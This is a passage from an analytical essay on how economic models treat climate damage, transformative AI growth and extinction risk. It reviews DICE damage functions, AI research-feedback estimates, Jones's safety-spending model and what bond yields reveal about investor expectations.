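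This evidence counts mainly against climate sensitivities near 2°C. It raises the probability of 4°C or 5°C, which the IPCC already considered possible, but has much less bearing on 8°C. Trust and colleagues say in one place that the evidence points to a risk that sensitivity is high, and in another that it is strong evidence that sensitivity is close to the top of the range. The weaker claim fits their evidence, because they note that the ancient estimates depend on how researchers treat slow feedbacks and that the recent acceleration may include temporary factors.

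Under the DICE damage function, a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually reduces output by 3.1% if climate sensitivity is 3°C and by 8.7% if it is 5°C. Under Weitzman's function, the losses are 2.9% and about 25%. An economist who adds a realistic range of sensitivities to a model but keeps a gentle damage function like DICE's will therefore still find that the tail hardly matters.

### Thresholds, shocks and growth

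A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, as when thawing permafrost releases carbon that causes more thawing. The study Barrage and Nordhaus used for their extra 1%, *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* by Dietz, Rising, Stoerk and Wagner (2021), combined earlier models of eight tipping points, including permafrost, the Amazon, the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets and the main Atlantic current. Together, the tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with about a 10% chance of more than doubling it. Permafrost and methane from the ocean floor had the largest effects. Dietz and colleagues thought most of their figures were probably too low, because earlier researchers had not modelled some tipping points, some interactions between them and some kinds of harm.

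DICE represents these possibilities as a smooth addition to the damage function that grows with the square of warming, from 1% of output at 3°C to 4% at 6°C. This averaging hides how much a small chance of catastrophe reduces welfare. Suppose, for illustration, that the 1% stood for a 1-in-90 chance of losing 90% of consumption. The expected loss would still be 1%, but with a relative risk aversion of 2, expected utility would fall about ten times as much as it would from a certain 1% loss.

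DICE also calculates damage from average global temperature alone, so 3°C of warming causes the same loss whether it takes fifty years or three hundred. The studies behind the 1.6% figure mostly leave out extreme weather, ocean acidification, species loss and social unrest.

Damage estimates can be misleading even for sectors that the studies cover. Farming makes up about 4% of world output, so a modeller who values food at today's prices could count the loss of half of all harvests as a 2% loss, even though other goods cannot replace food. Such a shortage would raise prices, and governments might ban exports or collapse, but a calculation that adds up sectors one at a time omits these reactions.

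In *The missing risks of climate change* (2022), Rising and colleagues grouped the risks that economic models omit by why they are missing. Some are missing because economists have not yet taken up what natural scientists know. Others vary too much from place to place for an average to capture, or arise when one harm sets off another. Researchers know about a further group but understand those risks too poorly to quantify them, and the last group contains risks nobody has identified. More research can shrink the first group fairly quickly but can do little about the last. Rising and colleagues argued that decision-makers should still include unquantified risks, through qualitative assessment if necessary, because leaving a risk out gives it a value of zero.

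The most important omission may be damage to growth itself. In DICE, the climate does not affect productivity growth. A hot decade reduces that decade's output, and it reduces later output only through lost investment. But if warming slowed productivity growth, losses would accumulate. Cutting growth from 1.5% to 0.7% a year would leave output 55% lower after a century, although no single year would look like a disaster. Economists disagree about whether warming slows productivity growth, and their estimates depend on this more than on almost anything else in the damage function.

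### Asking 68 climate scientists

When data are lacking, researchers can ask experts for structured judgements, which is called expert elicitation. *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, published in February 2026, used this method with climate scientists. A team at the University of Exeter led the work with Carbon Tracker, a think tank that has campaigned for years against what it sees as investors' underpricing of climate damage. Jesse Abrams was the lead author, and the Aurora Trust funded the work.

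According to Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources* page, 68 scientists from 12 countries gave anonymous answers in a survey and workshops. They expected damage to spread between sectors through trade, finance and migration, and eventually to undermine the conditions for growth. They thought local heatwaves, floods and droughts do most of the harm while barely affecting the global average. They also objected to measuring harm by GDP, which leaves out deaths and ruined ecosystems. Carbon Tracker's *Key Resources* page notes that GDP can even rise after a disaster because people spend money on rebuilding.

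The report also proposes new damage functions that incorporate the scientists' judgements. *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary by Altiorem, an online library of sustainable-finance research, gives losses of 44 to 88% of GDP at 3°C in one passage and 43 to 88% at 3 to 4°C in another. Even the lower end of each range is about fourteen times the DICE figure for 3°C.

The elicitation is good evidence of what these scientists believe. They know how much more often deadly heatwaves strike at 3°C than at 1.5°C, and whether several farming regions are likely to have droughts in the same year. But the resulting fall in output depends on trade, technology, migration and government, which they do not study. Their agreement that current damage functions are too low therefore deserves more weight than any particular percentage they gave.

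People who accept an invitation to discuss what is wrong with damage functions may be more critical of them than their colleagues are. Sixty-eight matching opinions can also come from the same few papers, and would then amount to far fewer than 68 independent pieces of evidence. The report itself found that records of past disasters explain too little of the variation in losses to distinguish one shape of damage function from another, which is as fair a criticism of a curve that reaches 88% as it is of the squared term in DICE.

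Economists are less complacent about climate change than the dispute may suggest. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021), a research centre at New York University, invited 2,169 economists to take a survey, and the 738 who responded widely agreed that reaching net-zero emissions by about 2050 would probably be worth the cost.

*Parasol Lost* has even steeper damage curves. Trust and colleagues borrowed a method from insurance called reverse stress testing, in which a company assumes it has gone bankrupt and works backwards to possible causes. Following the economist Steve Keen, they assumed that people cannot adapt beyond a certain temperature and drew curves in which losses approach 100% of GDP at 4°C or 5°C. They acknowledge that the curves do not model individual harms.

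This is a sensible exercise for a firm that wants to find its weak points, but it assumes the probability that 4°C would destroy the world economy rather than estimating it. On the curves, damage overtakes economic growth of 3% a year somewhere between 1.5°C and 2°C. That prediction can be tested soon, since Trust and colleagues expect the world to pass 2°C before 2050 unless policy changes.

### Higher estimates and a retraction

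Climate economists have responded to their critics. The loss at a given temperature is almost twice as large in DICE-2023 as in the 2016 version. Barrage and Nordhaus also ran the model with a damage function from Howard and Sterner's review of the literature, which gives a 9% loss at 3°C. Using this function raised the social cost of carbon to $124 and made a 2°C limit worthwhile on ordinary cost-benefit grounds.

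Other researchers have replaced single values with ranges. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022), Rennert and colleagues ran a different model, GIVE, many times, randomly drawing values for economic growth, climate sensitivity, damage and discounting. The mean social cost was $185 a tonne of CO2, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $44 to $413. DICE gives a similar figure, $176, at the same near-term discount rate of 2%.

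Their agreement is a reason to trust the arithmetic and the estimates of ordinary damages. GIVE counts damages from rising seas, changes in farming and energy use, and deaths from heat and cold. Repeating the calculation with different random values for these damages can never produce a war or the failure of a state. Ord and colleagues stressed this difference between uncertainty about a model's parameters and error in the model itself.

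Some recent statistical studies put the social cost much higher, above $1,000. In *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) found a way to test such estimates against actual growth. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) regularly publishes five-year growth forecasts for most countries, and its staff have generally not built climate projections into them. If warming reduces growth, the forecasts should be too high, and a correct damage function should explain part of the error.

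Emmerling and colleagues applied a range of published damage functions to the years 2011 to 2019. The best of them reduced the average error in IMF forecasts by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, or at most about 6%. Even this overstates their success, because the forecasts are too optimistic on average partly for reasons other than climate damage, and almost any function that predicts losses everywhere will make them more accurate. The most severe functions implied that some economies would shrink over this period, but those economies grew.

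This counts against the highest estimates, at least in the short run. Emmerling and colleagues caution that it does not necessarily invalidate long-term projections, since a small annual effect can build up over decades. Global temperature changed by only a fraction of a degree in the years they studied, so passing or failing their test does not establish whether a function is accurate at 4°C.

The best-known high estimate has since proved unreliable. In *The economic commitment of climate change* (*Nature*, 2024), Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research used data on more than 1,600 regions to estimate that warming would leave world income 19% lower by mid-century than it would otherwise be, with a likely range of 11 to 29%. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, adopted the work, and the network's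 estimate of end-of-century losses at 3°C rose from between 7 and 14% to about 30%, according to Altiorem.

Other economists then found that much of the result came from Uzbekistan, which produces about 0.1% of world output. Its regional figures for the late 1990s contained implausible swings. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Critics also showed that neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks, so data from 1,600 regions contain much less independent information than the original uncertainty range implied.

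Kotz and colleagues corrected the data, added controls for trends in the Uzbek figures and allowed for links between regions. Their new mid-century estimate was 17%, with a range of 6 to 31%. They agreed that these changes were too large for a correction, and *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025.

The central figure hardly changed in the end, and a loss of 17% would still be enormous. But the paper's long-run result depended on a few years of bad data from one country, and the paper had passed peer review at a leading journal and changed the scenarios that central banks use. Ord and colleagues' question about how often an argument contains a serious flaw applies to alarming estimates as well as reassuring ones.

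### What a model without collapse can tell us

Suppose a reader thinks 6°C of warming has a 10% chance of bringing down industrial civilization, and then learns that DICE puts the loss at that temperature at 12.5% of global output. How much should her estimate change?

DICE's 12.5% figure for 6°C should not change a reader's estimate of the probability of collapse. No equation in DICE describes a collapse, so the model would give 12.5% whether collapse at 6°C was certain or impossible. By Bayes' rule, a result that is equally probable either way is not evidence for either. It is therefore a mistake to cite the figure as proof that civilization would survive, or to treat the omission as a sign that modellers are hiding a catastrophe. The curves in *Parasol Lost* are not evidence about collapse either, because they would reach 100% at 4°C even if people could adapt to it.

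A model could provide evidence about collapse if it included the steps that might lead to it, such as several harvests failing at once, export bans, famine and war, and if researchers could check each step against real cases. They could use past famines and wars for this, although none of them happened under 4°C of warming. A measure of lost output is badly suited to answering the further question of whether climate change could cause human extinction.

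DICE can still help with the decision, because it can be used to estimate what caution would cost. Barrage and Nordhaus measure each policy by the present value of all future consumption. In their calculation, the best policy is worth $6,659 trillion, and adding a 2°C limit lowers this to $6,647 trillion. The limit therefore costs about $12 trillion, or 0.2% of the total, provided that every country takes part and cuts emissions where it is cheapest.

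If a collapse would destroy a quarter of that total, the limit would need to reduce the chance of collapse by about 0.7 percentage points to pay for itself. The break-even reduction would be larger if countries cooperated badly or if the collapse came so late that discounting shrank the loss, and smaller if the loss fell on people who were already poor. DICE cannot estimate how much the limit would reduce the chance of collapse.

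## Growth models: how transformative AI is represented

DICE takes productivity growth as given. Transformative AI would change that growth, so economists study it with growth models, which explain output by the amount of capital and labour, the technology that combines them and the research that improves the technology. The models share many of their equations, but their results range from an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year to output that becomes infinite in a finite time. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about how far machines can replace people.

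### Adding up cheaper tasks

The low figure comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024. The paper treats the economy as a large set of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper. It applies a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain in total productivity is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

If AI cuts costs by 14% within ten years in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity will be 0.7% higher at the end of the decade (0.05 × 0.14), a gain of 0.07 percentage points a year. These inputs are only illustrative, but the result matches Acemoglu's. According to the podcast notes to *Will AI transform economic growth?*, he estimated the share of the economy affected by multiplying the share of jobs that AI was likely to affect by the fraction of their tasks it could perform.

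The theorem holds for small changes, so disputes about the result are mostly about the inputs. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum critique, examines why his estimate is so far below those of many other economists. If AI affected 40% of tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give a 20% gain over a decade, or nearly 2 percentage points a year. The economist Anton Korinek considers Acemoglu's figure a reasonable description of the AI that existed in 2024.

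AI can do more now, at least in software. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025. Evidence from the wider economy is much weaker. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

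That expectation works out to almost half a percentage point a year, about seven times Acemoglu's estimate. Executives may be wrong, and gains inside firms may not show up fully in national figures. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's own institute, presents three scenarios, the most modest of which adds less than half a point to GDP growth by 2030. So the 2024 inputs fit what most firms have seen so far, but they look low as a guide to the next decade.

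Even with better inputs, this method could not test whether growth could explode. It estimates a single gain in the level of productivity, spread over ten years. It also relies on each task's present share of costs, which would change completely if machines took over most tasks. The formula has no term for AI that improves AI.

### When machines can replace workers

Korinek says AI could speed up growth in two ways, through machines that reproduce themselves and machines that improve themselves. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the models of both.

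Whether machines can drive growth by reproducing depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily capital can take the place of labour. Below 1, each is of little use without the other, like shovels and people to dig with them. Above 1, a firm with enough machines can do without most of its workers. A common formula for output is

Y = [⅓K^ρ + ⅔L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

where K is capital, L is labour and ε is the elasticity of substitution. At ε = 1 it becomes K^(1/3) · L^(2/3), the form that DICE uses with slightly different exponents. The table holds labour and technology fixed and shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

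| Elasticity of substitution | Capital up 20% | Capital up 10-fold | Capital up 100-fold | Capital up 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.059 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.063 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.065 | 3.0 | 16 | 126 |
| Unlimited | 1.067 | 4.0 | 34 | 334 |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, output can never exceed 1.5 times its starting level, however many machines people build, because there are too few workers to use them. If the elasticity is infinite, a machine can do everything a worker does, and output grows in step with the number of machines.

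Growth can then continue without new inventions. If each machine produces output worth 0.6 of a machine each year, people invest a quarter of that output in new machines, and 5% of machines wear out each year, the stock of machines grows by 10% a year (0.25 × 0.6 − 0.05). If machines also get better at producing machines, the growth rate keeps rising.

Land and raw materials would limit this growth. Trammell and Korinek note that less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, and they model a case in which that share stays fixed at 5%. Growth then no longer accelerates forever, but an economy that grew at 2% a year before full automation would grow at about 27% a year afterwards, even if technology improved no faster than before. If nothing could replace some essential resource, growth would eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far away, since people use less than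 one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight.

The first column of the table shows why past data help so little. When capital per worker has risen by 20%, output differs by less than 1% across the four elasticities. Economists can estimate the elasticity better from wages and labour's share of income, and Trammell and Korinek cite a review that puts it at no more than 1 today. That estimate applies to existing machines, but these models represent transformative AI as a rise in the elasticity. Even a perfect estimate from twentieth-century data would not show whether that rise will happen.

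Trammell and Korinek decline to put probabilities on their scenarios, but they argue that if a machine that can do all human work is possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. This is a reason to expect the break at some point, though not by any particular date.

### When machines do the research

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out in 2017 how automation could also produce explosive growth through research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the result as a contest between diminishing returns and self-improvement.

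Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that research raises it at the rate

dA/dt = 0.05 · A^φ

with A = 1 at the start, so growth begins at 5% a year. If φ is below 1, each advance makes the next one harder to find and growth slows down. If φ is exactly 1, growth stays at 5%. Above 1, advances make further advances easier, growth speeds up, and A reaches infinity on a particular date.

After five years, technology has improved by 27% if φ is 0.5, by 28% if φ is 1 and by 31% if φ is 1.5. An economist could hardly tell these apart with real data. After 39 years, technology has reached 3.9 times its starting level if φ is 0.5, 7 times if φ is 1 and 1,600 times if φ is 1.5. If φ is 1.5, it becomes infinite a year later. Real technology can't become infinite, so that equation must fail before then, but the model doesn't show when.

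The evidence favours a value of φ well below 1 for research done by people. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from farming to semiconductors in which steady progress has required ever more researchers. AI that does research adds a new feedback loop, because better technology also supplies better researchers. This raises the effective value of φ, but past data cannot show by how much.

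Bottlenecks could still hold the process back. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, eight for writing code and two for running experiments. If AI makes the coding a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over two weeks. Speeding up the coding further would save almost no time, and the fivefold gain would happen only once. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

For these reasons, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would transform the economy, but automating research alone may not. Discussions of AI usually emphasize research instead, and tend to start from self-improving software.

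### Whether the research loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop. They asked whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more human researchers or computer chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

One is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research inputs. They set it at 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms (how little computing a given level of ability requires) have both roughly tripled each year. Another is how much an AI's abilities rise as algorithms improve. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and get 6.5, so each extra point requires about 15% more efficiency. The last number is how much an extra point raises research productivity.

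That gives a threshold of about 15%. If one extra point makes research 15% more productive, the additional research raises efficiency by another 15%, which produces the next point, and so on. Below the threshold, each round of gains is smaller than the last.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive. Assuming AI made no difference at the start of the period, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, or roughly 56% of the strength the feedback needed to sustain itself. By their formula, feedback of that strength would still more than double the growth that comes from adding people and chips.

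Cunningham and colleagues present this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and published estimates of its inputs put the result on both sides of the threshold. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would mean only about 4% per point. But they also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every part of AI development is counted. If research inputs still only triple, that lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed.

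The feedback also appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. A company chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August. However, spending measures how much researchers value the tools, and they may value them for saving effort on work that was never the bottleneck.

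A test by METR points the other way. Volunteers had made the training of a small language model 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of skilled work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on their record, and the models made only small contributions, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports. This fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), in which an AI agent is like a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. However, the models started from code that people had already optimized heavily, so the test is weaker evidence about research problems where easy gains remain.

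The speed of progress would not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show that the loop can become self-sustaining before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be very fast without a self-sustaining loop. An acceleration might also be limited to tasks that computers can check easily, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind is more likely in the near term, and it could leave GDP growth almost unchanged for a while.

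### Growth against extinction

None of the models described so far includes a catastrophe. Charles Jones added one in a 2024 paper on how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum summary for non-economists, explains the simplest version of his model, in which society can switch AI on, grow rapidly at some risk of extinction each year, and later switch it off.

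Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. Jones takes a year of life at today's living standards to be worth about six times a year's consumption. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, it is best to leave AI on for 40 years. Humanity would then face a 33% chance of extinction and, if it survived, would be 55 times as rich. If utility instead has an upper limit of 7 on the same scale, it is best to switch AI off after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

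Both cases have the same growth rate and yearly risk, and differ only in the value of being very rich. With the limit on utility, even infinite wealth is worth only one-sixth more than life today, so no amount of it could justify a risk above 1 in 7. Jones's result depends on how utility behaves at very high consumption, much as Weitzman's theorem depended on how it behaves near zero, and nobody has experience of either extreme.

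Jones also found that people might accept much larger risks if AI lowered mortality. An upper limit on the value of one year's consumption does not limit the value of living more years. Someone whose remaining years would double could accept almost a 50% risk and still expect to live as long as before. This may fairly describe what a selfish person would choose, but it leaves out later generations, who would lose everything if the gamble failed.

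Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compared scenarios in which AI takes over decision-making, ranging from abundance for everyone to human extinction. They found that a planner acting for humanity, with a level of risk aversion they consider realistic, would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If she could not eliminate that risk, she would often prefer not to develop transformative AI. They could reverse this preference only by letting utility grow without limit, and even then she would pay heavily for safety.

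Growth may also pay for protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell describe a "time of perils" in which humanity has dangerous technology but is not yet rich enough to spend what safety requires. If this period lasted a century with a risk of 0.2% a year, the total risk would be 18%. Faster growth that shortened the period to fifty years would reduce the total to about 10%.

The argument for hurrying works for dangers that threaten people every year until they can afford protection. If the danger comes from building each new technology, hurrying doesn't reduce it and leaves less time to make the technology safe. Jones cites a model by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society may do best to delay a transformative technology whose harms are irreversible. Nobody has shown which of these two kinds of danger AI more closely resembles.

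### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes AI's arrival as given and considers how much to spend on making it less dangerous. United States agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person (1% × $10 million), more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000).

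That stretches a value based on much smaller risks, and few people could hand over more than a year's income. Jones's full model allows for this by making each further unit of spending hurt more. It also allows for safety spending that doesn't work very well. The best amount s, as a share of income, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · V

where δ is the risk of extinction and V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption, about 180. The term η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so spending almost 2% of income would be justified.

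Jones's main calculation assumes that the risk comes once, after ten years, and that money can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. The calculation also assumes that people care only about their own lives. The table keeps these assumptions and changes only how likely extinction would be if nothing were spent on safety. The first and last rows follow from his equations, and the first agrees with his statement that a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending.

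| Assumed risk of extinction | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | about 40% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was zero in 33% of the runs, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it, and at least 1% in 65% of them.

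The simulations show how the answer varies with the inputs, but not whether the inputs are right. Jones drew the risk from a uniform distribution between 0% and 2%, so the 1% average was his assumption. He cites a survey of AI researchers as a reason to take the danger seriously, and Growiec and Prettner list expert guesses that range from 0% to almost 100%. All these models assume a probability of catastrophe rather than estimate it, so the finding that 15.8% of GDP is worth spending is not evidence that extinction is more likely.

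An economist who expects no catastrophe could therefore accept every equation and still reject the spending. In *I think we will be ok*, a response to Jones, Joshua Gans doubts the danger itself. For readers who are unsure of the risk, the model is more useful for finding how high the risk must be to justify a given level of spending. Under the main assumptions, spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.26%. Comparing that number with one's own view is easier than defending an exact probability.

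How well safety spending works is just as uncertain as the risk. No data show that spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk, and the first few billion dollars may do far more good than the last trillion. If money could eliminate at most a fifth of the risk, the best share of GDP to spend would fall from 15.8% to 5.9%. That would still justify substantial spending, but research on what reduces the risk would be very valuable before anyone committed a tenth of the economy to safety.

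Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's core conclusion but points out that Jones does not say who would do the spending. In Jones's model, one person decides for everyone. A real government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would spend too little, because its efforts would also protect people in other countries, and each government might wait for others to pay.

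### Ordinary growth as the default

Many economists would still start from ordinary growth. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, through electricity, cars and computers, each of which must have looked exceptional at the time. Firms take years to reorganize around a new technology, and most of the executives in the 2026 survey had seen no effect from AI yet. Physical and political limits can cause further delays. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

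Extrapolating from steady 2% growth is a good way to forecast next year's GDP, but as an argument against transformative AI, it assumes that the event in question will not happen. The 2% record comes entirely from a period when no machine could replace workers in general, so it would look the same even if the elasticity of substitution were about to rise. Trammell and Korinek add that steady growth is itself recent. An economist in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous thousand years would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution.

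The survey of executives is somewhat better evidence, since transformative AI would probably affect some firms before it affected all of them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. She thinks survey results like these would be 90% likely if it were not going to arrive by then, and 70% likely if it were. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall to about 16%. It should fall further if she expected a long period of visible gains before transformative AI arrived.

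The reply to the sceptics shows that the growth record is weak evidence against a break, but it provides no evidence for one. Anyone could defend a prediction of any unprecedented event in the same way. A case for transformative AI therefore needs evidence of what AI systems can do and how much they speed up research.

Some of that is measurable. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research budgets between people, data, experiments and running AI models. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to see how well one substitutes for the other. An attempt to infer this from past prices and spending was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on the share of research spending that goes on running AI models.

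## Market prices: what bonds, shares and insurance reveal

Growth models take the probability of a boom or a catastrophe as given. Market prices might provide an estimate, since investors can profit by acting on their beliefs. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 forum post that the prices of ordinary government bonds reflect what investors expect from transformative AI. Their argument is the best case for using prices as evidence, because it applies whether AI brings great wealth or extinction.

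### Why lenders would ask for more

A person who lends money gives up consumption now for more later. She will want a high interest rate if she expects to be much richer by then, because extra consumption will do little for her. She will also want a high rate if she thinks she may die before she can spend the repayment.

Suppose she lends one unit for a year at a real interest rate r, which is the rate after inflation. Let ρ be her impatience, h the chance that money becomes worthless during the year, and C₀ and C₁ her consumption now and next year. Lending and spending are equally attractive to her when

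1 = (1 + r) · (1 − h) · E[u′(C₁)/u′(C₀)] / (1 + ρ)

where u′ is the value of an extra unit of consumption. If consumption grows steadily at a rate g and relative risk aversion is η, this becomes approximately

r = ρ + h + ηg

Economists call the version without h the Ramsey rule. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and η at 1. The real interest rate is then 3% if growth is 2%, and 31% if growth is 30%. With 2% growth and a 10% chance of extinction each year, it is about 13%.

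Explosive growth and extinction would both make future money less valuable to a lender, so the prospect of either raises interest rates. After fifteen years of 30% growth, people would consume 51 times as much as before, and an extra unit of consumption would be worth about a fiftieth of what it is worth now. In a model that Chow and colleagues built, raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the 30-year real interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Interest rates might therefore indicate how much investors expect AI to change the world, but they would be of little use for judging whether the change is good.

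### Interest rates implied by AI forecasts

Chow and colleagues used the model to calculate what interest rates would be if investors believed a well-known forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. They gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, or a little over 60% in total. They assumed that its arrival would bring a 15% chance of extinction and otherwise growth of 30% a year.

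With these beliefs, the 30-year real interest rate would be 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. A 50% chance of it arriving within ten years would add 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance within five years would add 13.

Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4% in autumn 2021. The rate on 30-year American inflation-linked bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. From these low rates, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake.

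This is good evidence that few investors expected transformative AI within ten years, since an increase of 6.5 points would be hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence about whether they gave it a moderate probability. In the same model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raises the rate by 1.1 points, and a 10% chance raises it by 0.5. The model put the rate without AI at 2.8%, which is 1.2 points above the actual rate, and that error is larger than the effect of a 20% chance.

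By the end of 2025 the 30-year real yield had risen to around 2.6%. The model predicts a rise of roughly one percentage point if investors go from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. But yields rise for many reasons. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin himself was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates. Klein's *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026) argued in August that real rates were lower than even a productivity boom like that of the 1990s would imply, when output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years.

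### Whether rates have followed growth and danger

The argument depends on evidence that interest rates rise when people expect faster growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years, covering 89 countries. They took rates from inflation-linked bonds where these existed and otherwise subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. They also adjusted for each government's estimated default risk.

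When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 percentage point, or about 0.5 on average. Nearly all the estimates were statistically significant. According to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the June 2026 version of the paper still finds that medium-term real rates are higher when people expect faster growth and when faster growth follows.

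The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is uncertain. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates. To limit the effect of outliers, Chow and colleagues also dropped cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although most results held with those cases included. Transformative AI as they define it would raise growth by about 28 percentage points. Using their estimate to predict how it would affect interest rates therefore means extrapolating far beyond the changes they studied, much as DICE does for damage at 10°C.

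There is less evidence about extinction, because nobody has a record of how its probability changed, so Chow and colleagues relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment lengthened people's lives, and they saved more and spent more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

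These people expected to die while the world carried on. Someone who fears extinction may still plan for survival, since planning helps only if she survives. Under the theory, she should still save less, because she can enjoy her savings only if she lives. Whether people do save less when the whole world is in danger is unknown.

### How large a probability would have to be

Even if the theory is exactly right, small probabilities barely affect yields. If p is the chance that money becomes worthless within 30 years, the annual yield on a 30-year bond rises by about (1 − p)^(−1/30) − 1.

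| Chance that money becomes worthless within 30 years | Increase in the 30-year real yield, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 2.3 |

If a bond pays a single sum in 30 years, a 10% chance that the payment will be worthless lowers the bond's price by 10% but raises its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points. The 30-year American real yield rose by two points in 2022 alone, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy were more likely causes than AI. To detect the 0.35-point effect, an analyst would have to know the combined effect of everything else to within a fraction of a point.

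A risk of around 1% is too small for analysts to detect in bond yields, even though a government might reasonably spend a great deal to remove it. The informal 2008 survey at Oxford, for example, gave a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. If the yearly risk were constant, it would add about 0.02 percentage points to yields.

A price also averages the views of people who disagree, giving more weight to those with more money. Suppose investors with 5% of all wealth think there is a 50% chance that money will be worthless within 30 years, and everyone else puts the chance at zero. The wealth-weighted average is 2.5%, which adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the yield. Yields can therefore be low even when a few well-informed people are very alarmed.

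### When growth or disaster lowers rates

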